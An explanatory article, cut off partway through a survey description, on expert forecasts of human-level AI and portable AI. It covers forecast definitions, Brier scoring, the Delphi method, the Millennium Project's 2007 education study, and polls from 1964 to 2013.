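# Expert forecasts of smarter-than-human machines and of portable AI

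## What the forecasts claim and the terms they use

Since the 1960s, researchers have asked experts when machines will match or exceed human intelligence, and some have also asked when people will carry artificial intelligence (AI) with them. In 2006 and 2007, the Millennium Project, an international network of futures researchers, asked one panel about both in its study *Education and Learning Possibilities by the Year 2030*. A blog post, *AI* (2012), reproduces the wording. The panel judged how likely it was that by 2030 there would be machines "clearly smarter than humans in any way that 'smartness' can be measured". It also judged a scenario in which most people carry tiny computers that store their personal memories, talk with them as a person would, help with decisions, and quietly remind them of an acquaintance's name through an earbud.

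Both claims need a definition before they can be given a date. Pocket calculators have been better than people at arithmetic for half a century, so on one narrow measure machines became smarter long ago. But under the Millennium Project's wording, the claim is false if people still do better on even one sensible test. The claim about portable AI is just as loose. It is unclear whether an ordinary phone counts, or whether a device that answers questions must also recognise faces. Two forecasters who agree about everything engineers will build can still give dates decades apart if they define the claims differently.

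### Levels of machine ability

Human-level performance is the least demanding threshold in common use. In a survey of experts, Vincent Müller and Nick Bostrom asked about a machine that could do the work of "most human professions" at least as well as a typical person. A machine could meet this threshold without mastering every profession, and good surgeons and plumbers could still be much better than it, because the comparison is with an average practitioner. Walsh (2017) used much the same threshold in *Expert and Non-Expert Opinion about Technological Unemployment*.

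Grace, Salvatier and colleagues (2017), in *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?*, deliberately made Müller and Bostrom's definition stricter. Their high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) arrives when unaided machines "can accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers". They pointed out that earlier surveys, which used weaker definitions, should produce earlier dates, other things being equal. Müller and Bostrom had also called their threshold HLMI, as did Walsh, so a date for HLMI means little without its definition.

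In the stricter version, "unaided" excludes a person and a machine working as a team. "Every task", read literally, includes physical as well as mental work. "More cheaply" excludes a machine that outperforms a surgeon at a hundred times the price. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) reports the 2023 version of the survey, which told respondents to ignore aspects of a task where being human is an advantage in itself, such as acceptance as a jury member. It also told them to "Think feasibility, not adoption", so HLMI could arrive while nearly everyone still had a job. Respondents had to assume that science would continue without major negative disruption, so a reader using their dates to plan might want to allow for wars and collapses.

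Full automation of labour (FAOL) is about occupations rather than tasks. An occupation is fully automatable when unaided machines can do it better and more cheaply than human workers, and FAOL arrives when every occupation is fully automatable. Since an occupation is either one complicated task or a bundle of smaller ones, achieving HLMI should also achieve FAOL, or come very close. Respondents nevertheless predicted that FAOL would arrive more than sixty years after HLMI, and Grace and colleagues do not know why.

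The name "full automation of labour" may be part of the problem, because it suggests a world in which nobody works, whereas the definition again concerns only what machines could do. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a review for the research organisation RAND, describes FAOL as requiring economic deployment, the reading that survey respondents were told to set aside. The review also uses the "every task" meaning of HLMI in its summary but the older "most human professions" meaning in its chapter on definitions. Language models drafted most of the text and the human authors checked it. Researchers filling in a short questionnaire could also confuse capability with adoption, and Grace and colleagues list this confusion among the possible causes of the gap.

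Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is a looser and more popular term. It roughly means a system about as capable as humans across most kinds of mental work, but Sarma and colleagues collect several definitions. OpenAI's charter refers to "most economically valuable work". Some forecasters require a system to match the best human professionals at virtually all cognitive tasks, including learning new skills. Dan Hendrycks and colleagues instead compare a system with a well-educated adult across ten mental abilities taken from psychological theory. Other writers emphasize independence over ability, and count a system as AGI only if it can form and pursue complex goals without a person specifying the method. Most of these definitions leave out physical skill, so a system that can't do physical tasks could be AGI but not HLMI, which requires ability at "every task".

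Superintelligence is a higher standard than HLMI. Bostrom's *How Long Before Superintelligence?* reserves the term for an intellect "much smarter than the best human brains" in almost every area, from original science to good judgment and dealing with other people. The machine must therefore beat the best people by a large margin, but its price doesn't matter. A machine that was slightly better and slightly cheaper than human workers at everything would be HLMI but not a superintelligence. How quickly HLMI would lead to superintelligence is a separate forecast. In 2016, Grace and colleagues asked how likely it was that machines would be vastly better than humans at all tasks two years after HLMI.

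The Millennium Project's "smarter than humans" doesn't exactly match any of these definitions. It doesn't specify how much smarter the machines must be or what they may cost, and it covers only intelligence, so a machine that couldn't do a physical task such as folding a shirt might qualify. A machine could therefore meet this description without being HLMI, though HLMI would almost certainly meet it.

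### What counts as portable AI

Portable AI is AI that a person carries or wears and that helps with memory, information and decisions. A laboratory may build such a device years before shops sell it, and shops may sell it for years before most people own one. Sarma and colleagues similarly divide AI forecasts in general by whether they predict when a capability first exists, when widely used products contain it, or when it begins to have measurable effects on society. The delays between these stages vary widely. In American manufacturing, sector-wide productivity gains came two to four decades after the first adoption of electricity, whereas ChatGPT, OpenAI's chatbot, reached 100 million users within two months of its launch. A computer scientist who expects AGI by 2030 and an economist who expects no major effect on jobs until 2045 may therefore both be right.

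The 2007 claim about smarter-than-human computers is about invention and requires only that the machines exist, while the claim about portable AI is about adoption and requires most people to be carrying it. The second claim also depends on which population "most people" refers to, since most adults in South Korea is a far easier target than most adults on Earth. It also counts people who carry portable AI without using it, such as someone who has never opened the assistant on their phone.

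Portable AI could do its computing on the device itself or in a data centre. In its overview, the Millennium Project expected Moore's law, the regular doubling of the number of transistors on a chip, to give portable devices the processing power of a human brain. The next sentence describes people reaching the world's knowledge over a future version of the web. A device that does the work itself needs a powerful chip and a battery to run it, but can keep working without a signal. If the device sends each question to a data centre and plays back the answer, a modest handset is enough, but it needs a network connection and somebody has to pay for the service. The definition of portable AI above covers both arrangements, but a forecaster who was thinking only of computing on the device would have reason to give a later date.

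### Probabilities, years and medians

A probability forecast is a number between 0% (impossible) and 100% (certain). For an event that could happen in any year, the complete forecast is a curve that gives the chance that the event will have happened by 2030, 2040, 2050 and so on. The curve rises or stays level over time.

Survey teams estimate points on this curve with two kinds of question. In a fixed-year question, respondents give the probability that the event will happen by a stated year, such as 2040. In a fixed-probability question, they are given a probability, such as 50%, and estimate when the chance will reach it. *Forecasting AI Progress* (2022), which reports a 2019 survey of machine learning researchers, includes both kinds. In the main sample, respondents gave either the chance of human-level machine intelligence within 10, 20 and 50 years or the number of years until the chance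 reached 10%, 50% and 90%.

People give different forecasts when asked for the year by which an event reaches a given probability than when asked for its probability by a given year. A perfectly consistent person whose 50% year is 2045 would also answer "50%" when asked for the probability by 2045. This inconsistency is a framing effect, a change in answers caused by the wording of a question when its content is the same or nearly so. Grace and colleagues found no clear guidance in the forecasting literature on which form is more accurate, so they averaged the two.

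The Millennium Project asked about only one year, 2030, so nobody can turn its panellists' answers into "the year experts expect" without guessing how each panellist thought the probability would change over time. A panellist who answered 40% might have put the 50% year at 2033 or at 2100, or might have thought the chance would never get that high. The large researcher surveys require less guessing because they collect three points from each respondent and fit a smooth curve to them.

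One way to summarize a group's answers is to report the answer of the median respondent, the person in the middle when all the answers are put in order. If five people give 2030, 2035, 2045, 2070 and 2150 as their 50% years, the median is 2045, while the last answer raises the mean to 2066. The median can also include answers of "never", which cannot be averaged. The median respondent here thinks the event is as likely to happen by 2045 as to happen later or not at all, which is different from predicting that it will happen in 2045.

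The survey team produces an aggregate forecast by averaging all the respondents' probability curves, year by year. Suppose three people put the chance of an event by 2040 at 10%, 20% and 90%. The average is 40%, twice the median of 20%, because one person gave a much higher estimate than the others. The Millennium Project also reported averages.

### Checking a forecast

A resolution criterion is a rule, set before the outcome is known, for deciding whether a forecast event happened. For portable AI, it might specify a list of functions, a population, a share of that population and the household survey used to check the result. Writing such a rule is harder for vague terms like AGI. Sarma and colleagues observe that forecasting platforms such as Metaculus, a website that pools its users' predictions, have to choose concrete tests, and that these tests narrow the definition of the event. A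 narrower definition is easier to meet, so the platforms' dates are probably earlier than those from surveys with broader definitions. In the surveys, the definition of HLMI and the two items from 2007 specify no test or judge, so honest people could look at the same machines in 2030 and disagree about whether the forecasts had come true.

Once there is a clear outcome, the Brier score measures how close a probability came to it. The score is the squared difference between the stated probability, *p*, and the outcome, *o*, which is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not:

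score = (*p* − *o*)²

A 60% forecast has a Brier score of (0.6 − 1)² = 0.16 if the event happens and (0.6 − 0)² = 0.36 if it does not. Lower scores are better. A perfect forecast scores 0, total confidence in the wrong outcome scores 1, and a 50% forecast scores 0.25 whatever happens. Brier (1950), in *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability*, devised the score for weather forecasts. His original version adds the squared errors for "rain" and "no rain", so it runs from 0 to 2 and every score for a yes-or-no event is twice as large.

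Brier wanted a score that forecasters could not improve by misstating their beliefs. If a forecaster correctly believes that an event has a 60% chance, a forecast of 60% scores 0.16 six times in ten and 0.36 four times in ten, an average of 0.24. If she announces 100% to look decisive, she scores 0 six times in ten and 1 the other four, a worse average of 0.40. In general, when the true chance is *q* and the forecast is *p*, the expected score is (*p* − *q*)² + *q*(1 − *q*), which is smallest when *p* equals *q*.

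A single score is weak evidence of skill, because even a sound 60% forecast gets the worse of its two possible scores four times in ten. Brier's example used ten forecasts, and it rained on three of the ten occasions. Someone with no skill who said "30%" every time would have scored 0.42 on his scale, while the actual forecasts scored better, at 0.19. Forecasts of HLMI can't be scored as a series in this way, because HLMI can arrive only once, perhaps decades from now. Grace and colleagues suggested a partial solution. They had also asked about 32 nearer milestones, such as folding laundry and translating languages, and the milestones that respondents expected within a decade would give some evidence of how reliable the experts were. A forecast that an event will happen by 2030 can be scored as soon as the event happens, but if it doesn't happen, scoring has to wait until the deadline passes.

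### Kinds of evidence

The evidence on the two claims varies in quality. In a Delphi study, anonymous experts see the group's answers and reasons and may revise their own. The Millennium Project used a Real-Time Delphi, an online version without rounds in which each participant sees the current group answer immediately. Such a study can show where a panel settles after its members read each other's reasons, though they may converge out of conformity rather than knowledge. A small poll records what a few dozen specialists believed in a given year, and another few dozen might have answered differently. Large surveys can describe a profession, including how far its members disagree and, when repeated, how opinion changes. But the researchers who respond are not necessarily good at prediction. Grace and colleagues describe their respondents as experts in AI research, "not AI forecasting". Standing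 panels question the same people over time, and tournaments score experts' forecasts, sometimes alongside those of superforecasters, who have unusually accurate records in earlier tournaments. Both can test forecasting skill on questions that resolve within a few years, but Sarma and colleagues caution that success on short questions does not guarantee accuracy about something unprecedented. Written reasons can explain why people hold a view, but not how many hold it. The Imagining the Digital Future Center (2024) at Elon University, which gathers such answers from experts, calls its method a "nonscientific canvassing" and notes that the sample is not random. Only observed outcomes, such as test results, sales and ownership figures, can show that a forecast was wrong, and they must measure what was forecast. A record year for sales of smart glasses, for example, would not establish that most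 people wear them.

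## The 2007 Delphi study that asked about both

South Korea's Ministry of Education and Human Resources Development commissioned the study to inform its *Vision of Korea for 2030*. The ministry wanted to know how education might change anywhere in the world, so the questions weren't specific to Korea. The Millennium Project reviewed what futurists had written and listed 19 developments that might change how people learn by 2030.

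Most of the 19 items on the list have little to do with AI. They include home tests that tell people what to eat for better mental development, genes that parents use to raise their children's intelligence, school programmes against prejudice, and artificial microbes that live in the brain and help it work. Two items, "Portable artificial intelligence devices" and "Smarter than human computers", are about AI, and it has a smaller part in some of the others. In the item on e-teaching, for example, schools hire online teachers from around the world, who are increasingly AI programs.

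For each development, participants estimated how likely it was to happen by 2030, named factors that might help or hinder it, and described good and bad consequences. They could also propose developments missing from the list. The project's local groups in different countries selected the experts. Some 274 people signed in, and 213 of them answered at least one question.

### How a Delphi study works

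Researchers at the RAND Corporation, an American research institute, developed the Delphi method around 1960. The name was a joke about the Greek oracle. Theodore Gordon, who co-founded the Millennium Project and worked on early Delphi studies, recounts the history in *The Delphi Method* (2016). The RAND group believed that experts, especially when they agree, are more likely than other people to be right about their own field. But when they put experts in a conference room, the loudest person could win the argument, and people were reluctant to give up an opinion in front of their peers. One RAND project at the time combined horse-racing tipsters' predictions, which anyone could check within a day.

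Gordon explains the procedure with an imaginary study of when people will first land on Mars. The researchers recruit rocket scientists, geologists, planners from space agencies and some people who think a landing is a bad idea. In the first questionnaire, each person gives a date. The second shows everyone the range of dates and asks the people with the earliest and latest ones to reconsider and to give their reasons. Someone with a very late date might write that robots can do everything astronauts could, so there is little reason to pay for the trip. The researchers summarize these reasons, without names, and send them out in the third questionnaire with the group's new date. Participants can now dispute the reasons, and one might answer the robot argument by pointing out that somebody has to build habitats for later colonists. In the fourth questionnaire, everyone sees these arguments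 and gives a final date.

Gordon considers anonymity and feedback the two essential features of a Delphi study. Because nobody knows who gave which answer, a famous scientist's guess gets no extra weight, and she can change her mind without embarrassment. The researchers also rewrite participants' reasons in their own words, so good writers have no advantage. Feedback lets participants learn from each other, as they would in a meeting.

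Most Delphi panels have 15 to 35 members, too few and too deliberately chosen to represent a profession. Gordon warns that a panel's results don't even predict what another panel would say. The education study had 213 participants, which is unusually large for a Delphi, but the warning still applies because the nodes chose people for their knowledge rather than at random.

A Delphi round can easily take three weeks, so a three-round study lasts three or four months, and people drop out along the way. In a 1993 Delphi on population and the environment, researchers sent out 76 questionnaires and received 42 replies. Only 25 of those 42 people answered the second round.

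### Removing the rounds

Gordon and Pease's *RT Delphi* proposed a version of the Delphi method without rounds in 2006. Its example was a study that prioritized strategies against terrorist acts by a single deranged person. The education study was another early use of the method.

A participant in a Real-Time Delphi opens an online questionnaire and types in answers, such as 60 for a 60% likelihood. When she submits them, she sees the group's updated average and is asked to explain her answers. She can read everyone else's reasons and change her answers whenever she likes. If she comes back a minute or a week later, her earlier answers are still in the form, but the average may have changed and others may have added reasons.

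Some versions also show how much the group disagrees. In a sample display that Gordon reproduces, 60 people gave answers between 10 and 100, with an average of about 47. The software divides this range into five equal bands, which contain 14, 18, 13, 13 and 2 answers, from lowest to highest. A participant who had answered 90 would see that at most one other person was in her band. From the average alone, she would have learned only that her answer was high.

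The education study had no rounds, so participants saw later answers only if they returned to the site. Almost half (48%) of those who answered a question visited more than once, and the most frequent visitor came a dozen times. The rest, about 110 people, could react only to the answers that were already there. In the 1993 study, 60% of the people who answered the first round also answered the second. A second visit doesn't show that a participant reconsidered an answer, since they may have returned only to finish the questionnaire. The Millennium Project's summary reports how often people visited but not whether they changed their estimates.

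Participants also saw different group answers depending on when they responded. *Modifying the Delphi method with continuous real-time data analysis* (Steiner, 2026) makes this point about Durvey, a newer real-time platform that Benedikt Steiner helped to develop. Suppose a panellist puts the chance of smarter-than-human computers at 40%. If ten enthusiasts have answered before her, she may see an average of 80%, but if ten sceptics came first, she may see 20%. She might raise her estimate in the first case and lower it in the second, even though the full panel is the same. In a Delphi with rounds, everyone would have seen the same average. Durvey lets researchers hide the group's answers until a chosen number of people have responded. This should reduce the influence of the first few respondents, though Steiner gives no experimental evidence that it does.

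### Does feedback inform people or press them to conform?

Answers in a Delphi study usually move closer together. Sustainability Methods, an online guide to research methods, reproduces estimates that converged during an early RAND study of how many bombs a military campaign would require. Some researchers use convergence as a signal to stop. According to OTexts' *The Delphi method*, a chapter in an online forecasting textbook, a satisfactory consensus means only that the variation in answers has fallen by an amount the organisers find acceptable.

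It matters why the answers converge. Participants may have read a good argument and changed their minds, in which case the final average reflects more knowledge than the first. They may also have moved because they didn't like being the odd one out, or people with unusual opinions may have left between rounds. Gordon acknowledges that, because the method makes people justify extreme answers, someone without strong feelings may move to the middle to avoid the extra work.

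Fred Woudenberg, whose 1991 review Gordon quotes, found that Delphi was no more accurate than other methods and concluded that consensus came mainly from pressure on participants with extreme opinions. Harold Sackman had already attacked the method in the 1970s in *Delphi Critique*, which compares conventional Delphi with scientific standards for questionnaires and experiments on human subjects. Olaf Helmer, one of Delphi's inventors, replied angrily, and a forecasting journal devoted a whole issue to responses.

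Experiments that use questions with known answers can settle part of the dispute. Norman Dalkey ran such tests at RAND with obscure factual questions. More often than not, face-to-face discussion made a group's estimates less accurate, while anonymous feedback made them more accurate. The average error was also larger when the first answers were more spread out, so disagreement was a useful sign that a group didn't know the answer. But Gordon finds only weak support in Dalkey's work for the belief that a consensus of experts beats an individual forecast. It is also unclear how far the results apply to forecasts. When a group estimates the length of a river, one member may half remember the figure and another may know the length of a similar river, but nobody making a forecast about 2030 in 2007 could remember the answer.

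Gene Rowe and George Wright later reviewed comparisons between Delphi and other structured methods of group judgment, such as telling members to argue both sides of a question. The results were mixed, and Gordon quotes their conclusion that there was no clear reason to prefer any of these alternatives. This counters the claim that Delphi is worse than the other methods but doesn't establish whether it is better. Gordon concedes that Delphi is probably no more accurate than any expert. He values it as a way to collect ideas and find out exactly why experts disagree.

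Consensus can be weak evidence that a forecast is right. Pantanowitz, Manko and colleagues (2026), in *How does AI perform compared to human expert panels in medical Delphi*, repeated a study in which 24 experts had answered 180 questions about AI in pathology by 2030 and reached consensus on 141. In 2024, the researchers put the questions to three language models, asking each question five times at each of three settings for randomness. Every model reached consensus on more questions than the experts did, at every setting. But five answers from one model aren't five independent opinions, as Pantanowitz and colleagues acknowledge, and they could agree without being right. Experts who have all read the same books aren't fully independent either, though the problem is milder.

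The education study had no comparison group that gave estimates without feedback, so it's unknown how much conformity affected the results. According to the summary, each of the 19 items still had "its supporters and detractors". Disagreement was greatest for the items with averages in the middle of the scale, which included both AI items.

### What the two statements asked

The blog post *AI* is a copy of the project's list, made about five years later, with some Malay translations added and the end of one statement cut off. The copy seems reliable, because all eight developments that the project's summary identifies as the most and least likely appear in it under the same names. Each statement describes the world as if it were already 2030.

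The statement about portable devices makes at least six predictions:

- Most people carry tiny computers.
- The computers contain extensive personal memories.
- They interact with their owners "in human fashion".
- They recognise faces in the street and whisper who people are. In the example, this is a pilot whom the owner met at a party three years ago, and the device supplies his wife's name too.
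- They take part in personal decisions and supply information on the spot.
- Some people have nanobots, brain chips or tiny transceivers in their clothing.

The last prediction, about nanobots (microscopic robots), is very different from the others. A panellist could be certain that everyone would soon have a talking computer and still think that nobody would have nanobots by 2030. She should have given the statement a likelihood close to zero if she read it strictly, but she might have given it 90% if she treated the nanobots as an incidental detail. Averaging these answers assumes that panellists disagreed about the future, when they may only have read the question differently.

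The six predictions could each be likely without being likely to all come true. If they were independent and each had a 90% chance, the chance that all six came true would be 0.9⁶, or about 53%. They aren't independent, because the same progress in computing would help with several of them, so the chance of all six would probably be higher. But it couldn't be higher than the chance of the least likely prediction.

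The statement "Smarter than human computers" also has two parts. The first is that machines smarter than humans exist, and the second is that the roles and methods of education "are being reassessed everywhere". A panellist might have expected a few laboratories to have such machines by 2030 without expecting schools everywhere to have responded. Schools could also reassess their methods because of much less capable machines, if those machines could do students' homework.

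Gordon's own chapter lists this as a common mistake. His example is a question asking when bicycles will be made mostly of plastic and used for urban transport. Two people may give different dates because they disagree about plastics or about cycling, and the researcher can't tell which. He recommends trying the questions on a small group first and asking its members what they understood by them. The project was meant to gather comments as well as numbers, and a short scene with a whispering earbud probably gives people more to comment on than six bare propositions, but it makes the numbers hard to use.

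### How likely the panel thought they were

The Millennium Project's summary names the six developments with average likelihoods above 70% and the two below 40%, and reports that 14 of the 19 averaged above 50%. That leaves eight above 50% but no higher than 70%, and three from 40% to 50%.

| Average likelihood by 2030 | Number of developments | Which |
|---|---|---|
| Above 70% | 6 | Chemistry for brain enhancement; simulations; Web 17.0; life-long learning systems; just-in-time knowledge; public campaigns that promote learning |
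| Above 50%, up to 70% | 8 | Not named individually |
| From 40% to 50% | 3 | Not named individually |
| Below 40% | 2 | Genetically increased intelligence; artificial microbes that enhance intelligence |

Neither AI item is on either list, so both had averages between 40% and 70%. The summary's text gives no exact figure for either, so readers can't tell from it which of the two the panel thought more likely, or whether either was above 50%. The exact averages are part of the full study, which came out with the project's annual reports. The Millennium Project's *2007 State of the Future* (2007) prints an overview of the study from page 53 and puts the details on a CD with about 6,000 pages of the project's work. The reports up to 2012 and the project's online research system, the Global Futures Intelligence System, also include the study.

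"Chemistry for brain enhancement" meant safe drugs that improve intelligence, memory, attention, eyesight and coordination. It averaged above 70%, so the panel thought these drugs more likely by 2030 than either AI item. "Web 17.0", another item above 70%, had more in common with AI. It described a web that combined a large part of the world's knowledge, had a natural language interface and contained an intelligent subsystem that "understands" the logical rules connecting things. The panel apparently thought this sort of software more likely than portable AI carried by most people or smarter-than-human machines. The order is hard to interpret, though, because the items differed so much in how many things had to come true.

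An average in the middle can also hide a split. If half the panel put smarter-than-human computers at 20% and the other half at 80%, the average would be 50%, even though no panelist gave that answer. This is one reason Gordon tells researchers to report the median and the spread, and to take special care when the answers form two clusters. The public summary reports averages and describes the spread only in general terms, with agreement highest for the most and least likely items and lowest in between.

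Some of this pattern is a matter of arithmetic. On a scale from 0 to 100, answers with an average of *m* can have a standard deviation (a measure of spread) of at most

√(*m*(100 − *m*))

The largest possible standard deviation is 50 points when the average is 50% and 30 points when it is 90%, so a panel whose average is 90% can't disagree very much. At 75%, however, the maximum is 43 points, which leaves plenty of room for disagreement. If the items rated most likely averaged only a little above 70%, most of the extra agreement about them was probably real and not a result of this limit.

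### What respondents expected to help, hinder and follow

Most of the published comments are about the whole list rather than AI. Participants worried about who would pay for the new developments and who would get them. Many warned that people who could afford them early would gain an advantage in knowledge and intelligence over people who couldn't, and that this gap could make societies unstable. The Millennium Project took some comfort from the fact that the digital divide had begun to narrow in the preceding years.

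Culture was another obstacle, since one country might adopt a technology that raises intelligence while another rejects it because of a taboo. Schools and other institutions might resist, and some governments might ban or distort new ways of learning that threatened their power. Participants also feared unexpected consequences, but particularly from the biological items, so it would be wrong to count this as a worry about AI. They expected misuse as well. According to the summary, greater intelligence "will make even the bad guys smarter". Hackers might also break into a curriculum once teaching had moved online.

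One comment on "just-in-time" information is also relevant to portable AI: if everyone can look up an answer immediately, everyone with access can look like an expert, and real expertise becomes hard to find. The device in the portable AI statement would let its owner get immediate answers in private and so look like an expert.

The summary has much less about AI itself. Its overview gives faster chips as the reason to expect powerful portable devices, but this is the project's explanation and not necessarily the respondents'. It also covers only hardware. A chip with the processing power of a brain would still need software to hold a conversation, and the overview gives no separate reason to expect such software.

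The most specific comment is a prediction of a race to build "portable 'anti-artificial intelligence devices'" for self-protection, with no description of how they would work. The need for them is easy to imagine from the statement, since the pilot in the street never agreed to let a stranger's earbud announce his job and his wife's name. As more people carry recognition devices, everyone else is recognised more often, so the technology's success could create resistance to it.

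The study also raises the question of whether intelligent machines will think and reason differently from humans. If they do, they might be far ahead of people on some tests and behind on others for a long time. It would then be difficult for any machine, even an extremely useful one, to be smarter than people by every measure.

When asked what the list had left out, one participant suggested AI that could reconstruct and interpret extinct languages for historians and archaeologists. Others wanted universal translators and student computers that cost less than 100 dollars. Such a computer would address the worry about cost, although its proposer didn't mention AI.

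These comments are a useful record of what people thought of in 2007. The summary doesn't include the number of people who made each one, so one vivid remark about anti-AI devices may have come from a single person. The project also edited the suggestions before publishing them. The complete comments are in an appendix in the Global Futures Intelligence System.

### What the design can and can't support

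The panel, which was not made up of AI specialists, was also supposed to judge genetics, nutrition, psychology, brain chemistry and school policy, so nearly everyone on it must have been an amateur on most of the topics. Gordon considers the choice of participants the key to a good Delphi. He warns that if experts recommend each other, the organisers may end up with a clique. He suggests making a table with the necessary skills along the top and the candidates down the side, to show which skills are missing. For the two AI items, the columns might have included machine learning, chip design, consumer electronics and privacy law.

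AI researchers might not have done better on both items. They know more than most people about what machines can do, which should help them forecast smarter-than-human computers. But the portable AI statement depends mostly on what people will buy and put up with, and people who sell phones may know more about that.

Gordon describes several ways to send each question to the right people. One gives points for each relevant qualification and sends the question only to the people with the highest totals. For a question about materials, a materials specialist might get 10 points, any scientist 5 and a generalist 3. A simpler method asks participants to rate their own expertise and gives more weight to those who rate it highly, but people with good ideas may not want to begin by admitting ignorance. The education study's summary reports a single average for each item, across everyone who answered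 it.

Not every participant answered every question. Participants answered about 11 questions each, and each question received between about 100 and 181 answers. If the questions in this count are the 19 items, the average item had around 123 answers, or 58% of the panel. Skipping may have improved the results if people skipped questions they knew nothing about. It may equally have distorted them if enthusiasts for smart machines answered that item and people bored by it did not. Suppose that 100 people answered and gave an average of 55%, while the other 113 would have given an average of 35%. The average for the whole panel would then have been 44%, which is below even odds instead of above.

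The ranking is also weaker because respondents skipped items, so different people rated different ones. The blog post lists the portable devices tenth and the smarter computers eighteenth. If the questionnaire used the same order, anyone who gave up halfway would have rated the portable devices but not the smarter computers.

The project may have encouraged high estimates, too. Every item describes a change that has succeeded by 2030. The introduction to the summary reminds readers how much had changed since 1984 and predicts even greater changes in the next 23 years. The project aimed to make education ministers think about possibilities they might otherwise ignore, so an unlikely item was as useful as a likely one. It isn't clear how much of this framing the participants saw before they answered, and the two items below 40% show that they didn't accept everything. But a study meant to measure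 beliefs as accurately as possible would have included some items in which little changes.

The panel gave likelihoods only for 2030, so the study is better evidence of what a broad, internationally recruited group found plausible in 2007 than of when either kind of AI would arrive.

### The project's later Delphis

The Millennium Project continued to use Real-Time Delphi, on newer software it developed with the consultancy 4CF. It returned to AI in a long study of employment. Its *Future Work/Technology Scenarios, Workshops, and Strategies* (2017) describes a Delphi about the future of work and of several technologies, including AI, robotics and nanotechnology. The project used the answers to write three scenarios for 2050, which it took to workshops in different countries.

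More than 300 people from over 45 countries took part in that Delphi, according to The Millennium Project's *RTDelphi results* (2018). They included AI professionals and economists as well as futurists, so this time the project had recruited people with directly relevant knowledge. The workshops produced more than 250 proposals, and the project chose 20 of them for another Delphi, on education. Over 150 participants rated how effective and feasible each would be, from 1 (lowest) to 5 (highest).

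The proposal to "utilize robots and AI in education" scored 3.30 for effectiveness, fifteenth out of 20, and 3.14 for feasibility. A proposal to combine self-paced learning with teachers who act as coaches and use new AI tools scored higher, at 3.80 for effectiveness and 3.17 for feasibility. Participants may have preferred AI that assists a teacher to AI in general, or they may just have liked self-paced learning, since the proposal bundles the two, as the 2007 statements did. Teaching creativity, critical thinking and ethics ranked first for effectiveness, at 4.18.

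The comments are more practical than those of 2007. One participant wrote that AI tools would have to be very easy to use before teachers accepted them, and another wasn't sure that teachers needed AI to coach students at all. One worry was that automation might make complex skills obsolete before students had finished learning them. AGI appears in passing, in a remark that inquiry-based learning would suit AI well, "especially if we get to AGI". None of the 20 proposals had the panel estimate how likely AGI was or when it would arrive, so the 2018 education Delphi provides no new estimate to compare with the one from 2007.

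## Small expert polls from 1964 to 2018

### RAND's long-range study of 1964

Theodore Gordon had asked experts about intelligent machines more than forty years before the education study. As a consultant to RAND, he ran a Delphi survey with Olaf Helmer about the next fifty years. *Report on a Long-Range Forecasting Study* (Gordon and Helmer, 1964) describes six panels, on scientific breakthroughs, population, automation, space, war prevention and weapons. Gordon and Helmer approached about 150 people, and 82 answered at least one questionnaire. Just over half of the 82 were RAND staff or consultants. Each panel had four rounds and returned an average of 14.5 questionnaires per round.

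Gordon and Helmer first asked the automation panel when computing machines would become the most significant intelligence on earth, and the middle half of the answers extended to "never". They then asked instead when a machine would comprehend standard IQ tests and score above 150. The median answer was 1995. In the last round they explained that "comprehend" meant only that the machine could respond to questions printed in English, perhaps with diagrams. The median moved to 1990, with half of the answers between 1984 and 2000.

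They cite this as an example of how clearer wording can bring a panel closer to agreement. But the new question was also much easier. A machine could score 150 on an IQ test and be useless at nearly everything people are paid to do, so the 1990 date is not a forecast of HLMI or of machines smarter than humans in every way.

The panels disagreed more about events further away. If the median date for an event was *x* years in the future, the middle half of the answers ran, on average, from about 2*x*/3 to 5*x*/3 years. For a median date of 1990, which was 26 years away in 1964, this gives a range from 1981 to 2007. The panel therefore agreed about the IQ machine rather more than usual.

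Two panels considered a "man-machine symbiosis", in which people extend their intelligence through a direct electromechanical link between the brain and a computer. The science panel's median forecast was 2020, with the middle half of answers running from 1990 to never. The automation panel's median was 2010, with the middle half running from 1985 to 2600. The idea, which surprised Gordon and Helmer, resembles the brain chips in the 2007 statement on portable AI. One automation questionnaire also listed pocket-size high-speed computers, which are closer to the rest of that statement, but the panel's published results omit them.

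### Polls between 1972 and 2011

In 1972, the AI researcher Donald Michie asked 67 British and American computer scientists working in or near machine intelligence how many years it would take to build computers with intelligence "at adult human level". *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence* (Müller and Bostrom, 2016) reproduces the results: 0 for five years, 1 for ten, 17 for twenty, 19 for fifty and 25 for more than fifty. The paper labels these figures as percentages, but they total only 62, so they may be numbers of people. Either way, the median answer is fifty years, which would be 2022. Michie also asked about the risk that intelligent machines would eventually take over human affairs. About half of those who answered considered it negligible, and most of the others considered it substantial.

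In 2006, a conference at Dartmouth College marked fifty years since the workshop there that launched AI as a field. The audience, which included all the surviving members of the workshop, voted on the earliest date when machines would be able to simulate learning and "every other aspect of human intelligence". Of the 123 people who voted, 50 chose more than fifty years and another 50 chose never. Some of those who chose never may have been thinking of consciousness or emotion, since "every other aspect" could include either.

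The following August, Bruce Klein, then of the AI company Novamente and the Singularity Institute, ran an informal survey on when greater-than-human AI might appear. His question was closer than Michie's to the Millennium Project's because it required machines to exceed people, not just equal them. Müller and Bostrom mention in a footnote that the survey produced a few numerical results and some interesting comments, but they leave it out of their comparisons.

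Seth Baum, Ben Goertzel and Ted Goertzel surveyed 21 people at a conference on AGI in 2009 and got answers very different from those of the Dartmouth audience. The median years the respondents gave for a 50% chance were 2030 for passing a third-grade school exam, 2040 for passing the Turing test (in which a machine has to pass as human in a typed conversation) and 2045 for research worthy of a Nobel Prize. The paper forms were not anonymous, so respondents lacked the protection from peer pressure that a Delphi provides. Afterwards, 18 of them answered more questions by email.

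In 2011, Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom polled 35 people at another conference, the Winter Intelligence Conference. The forms were anonymous, and the median year for a 50% chance of human-level machine intelligence was 2050. Many attendees had also been at the 2009 AGI conference, so the later date may not reflect the views of a separate group.

### Müller and Bostrom's four groups

Müller and Bostrom wanted a larger and more varied sample than these polls had, so they invited four groups to take part in theirs in 2012 and 2013. The first group had attended a conference on the philosophy and theory of AI. They were mostly theorists and often sceptical of claims that progress would be easy. The second group had attended two linked conferences on AGI and its risks, and most of them did technical work. The other two groups were the members of the Greek Association for Artificial Intelligence,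 which admits only published researchers, and the 100 most cited living authors in AI.

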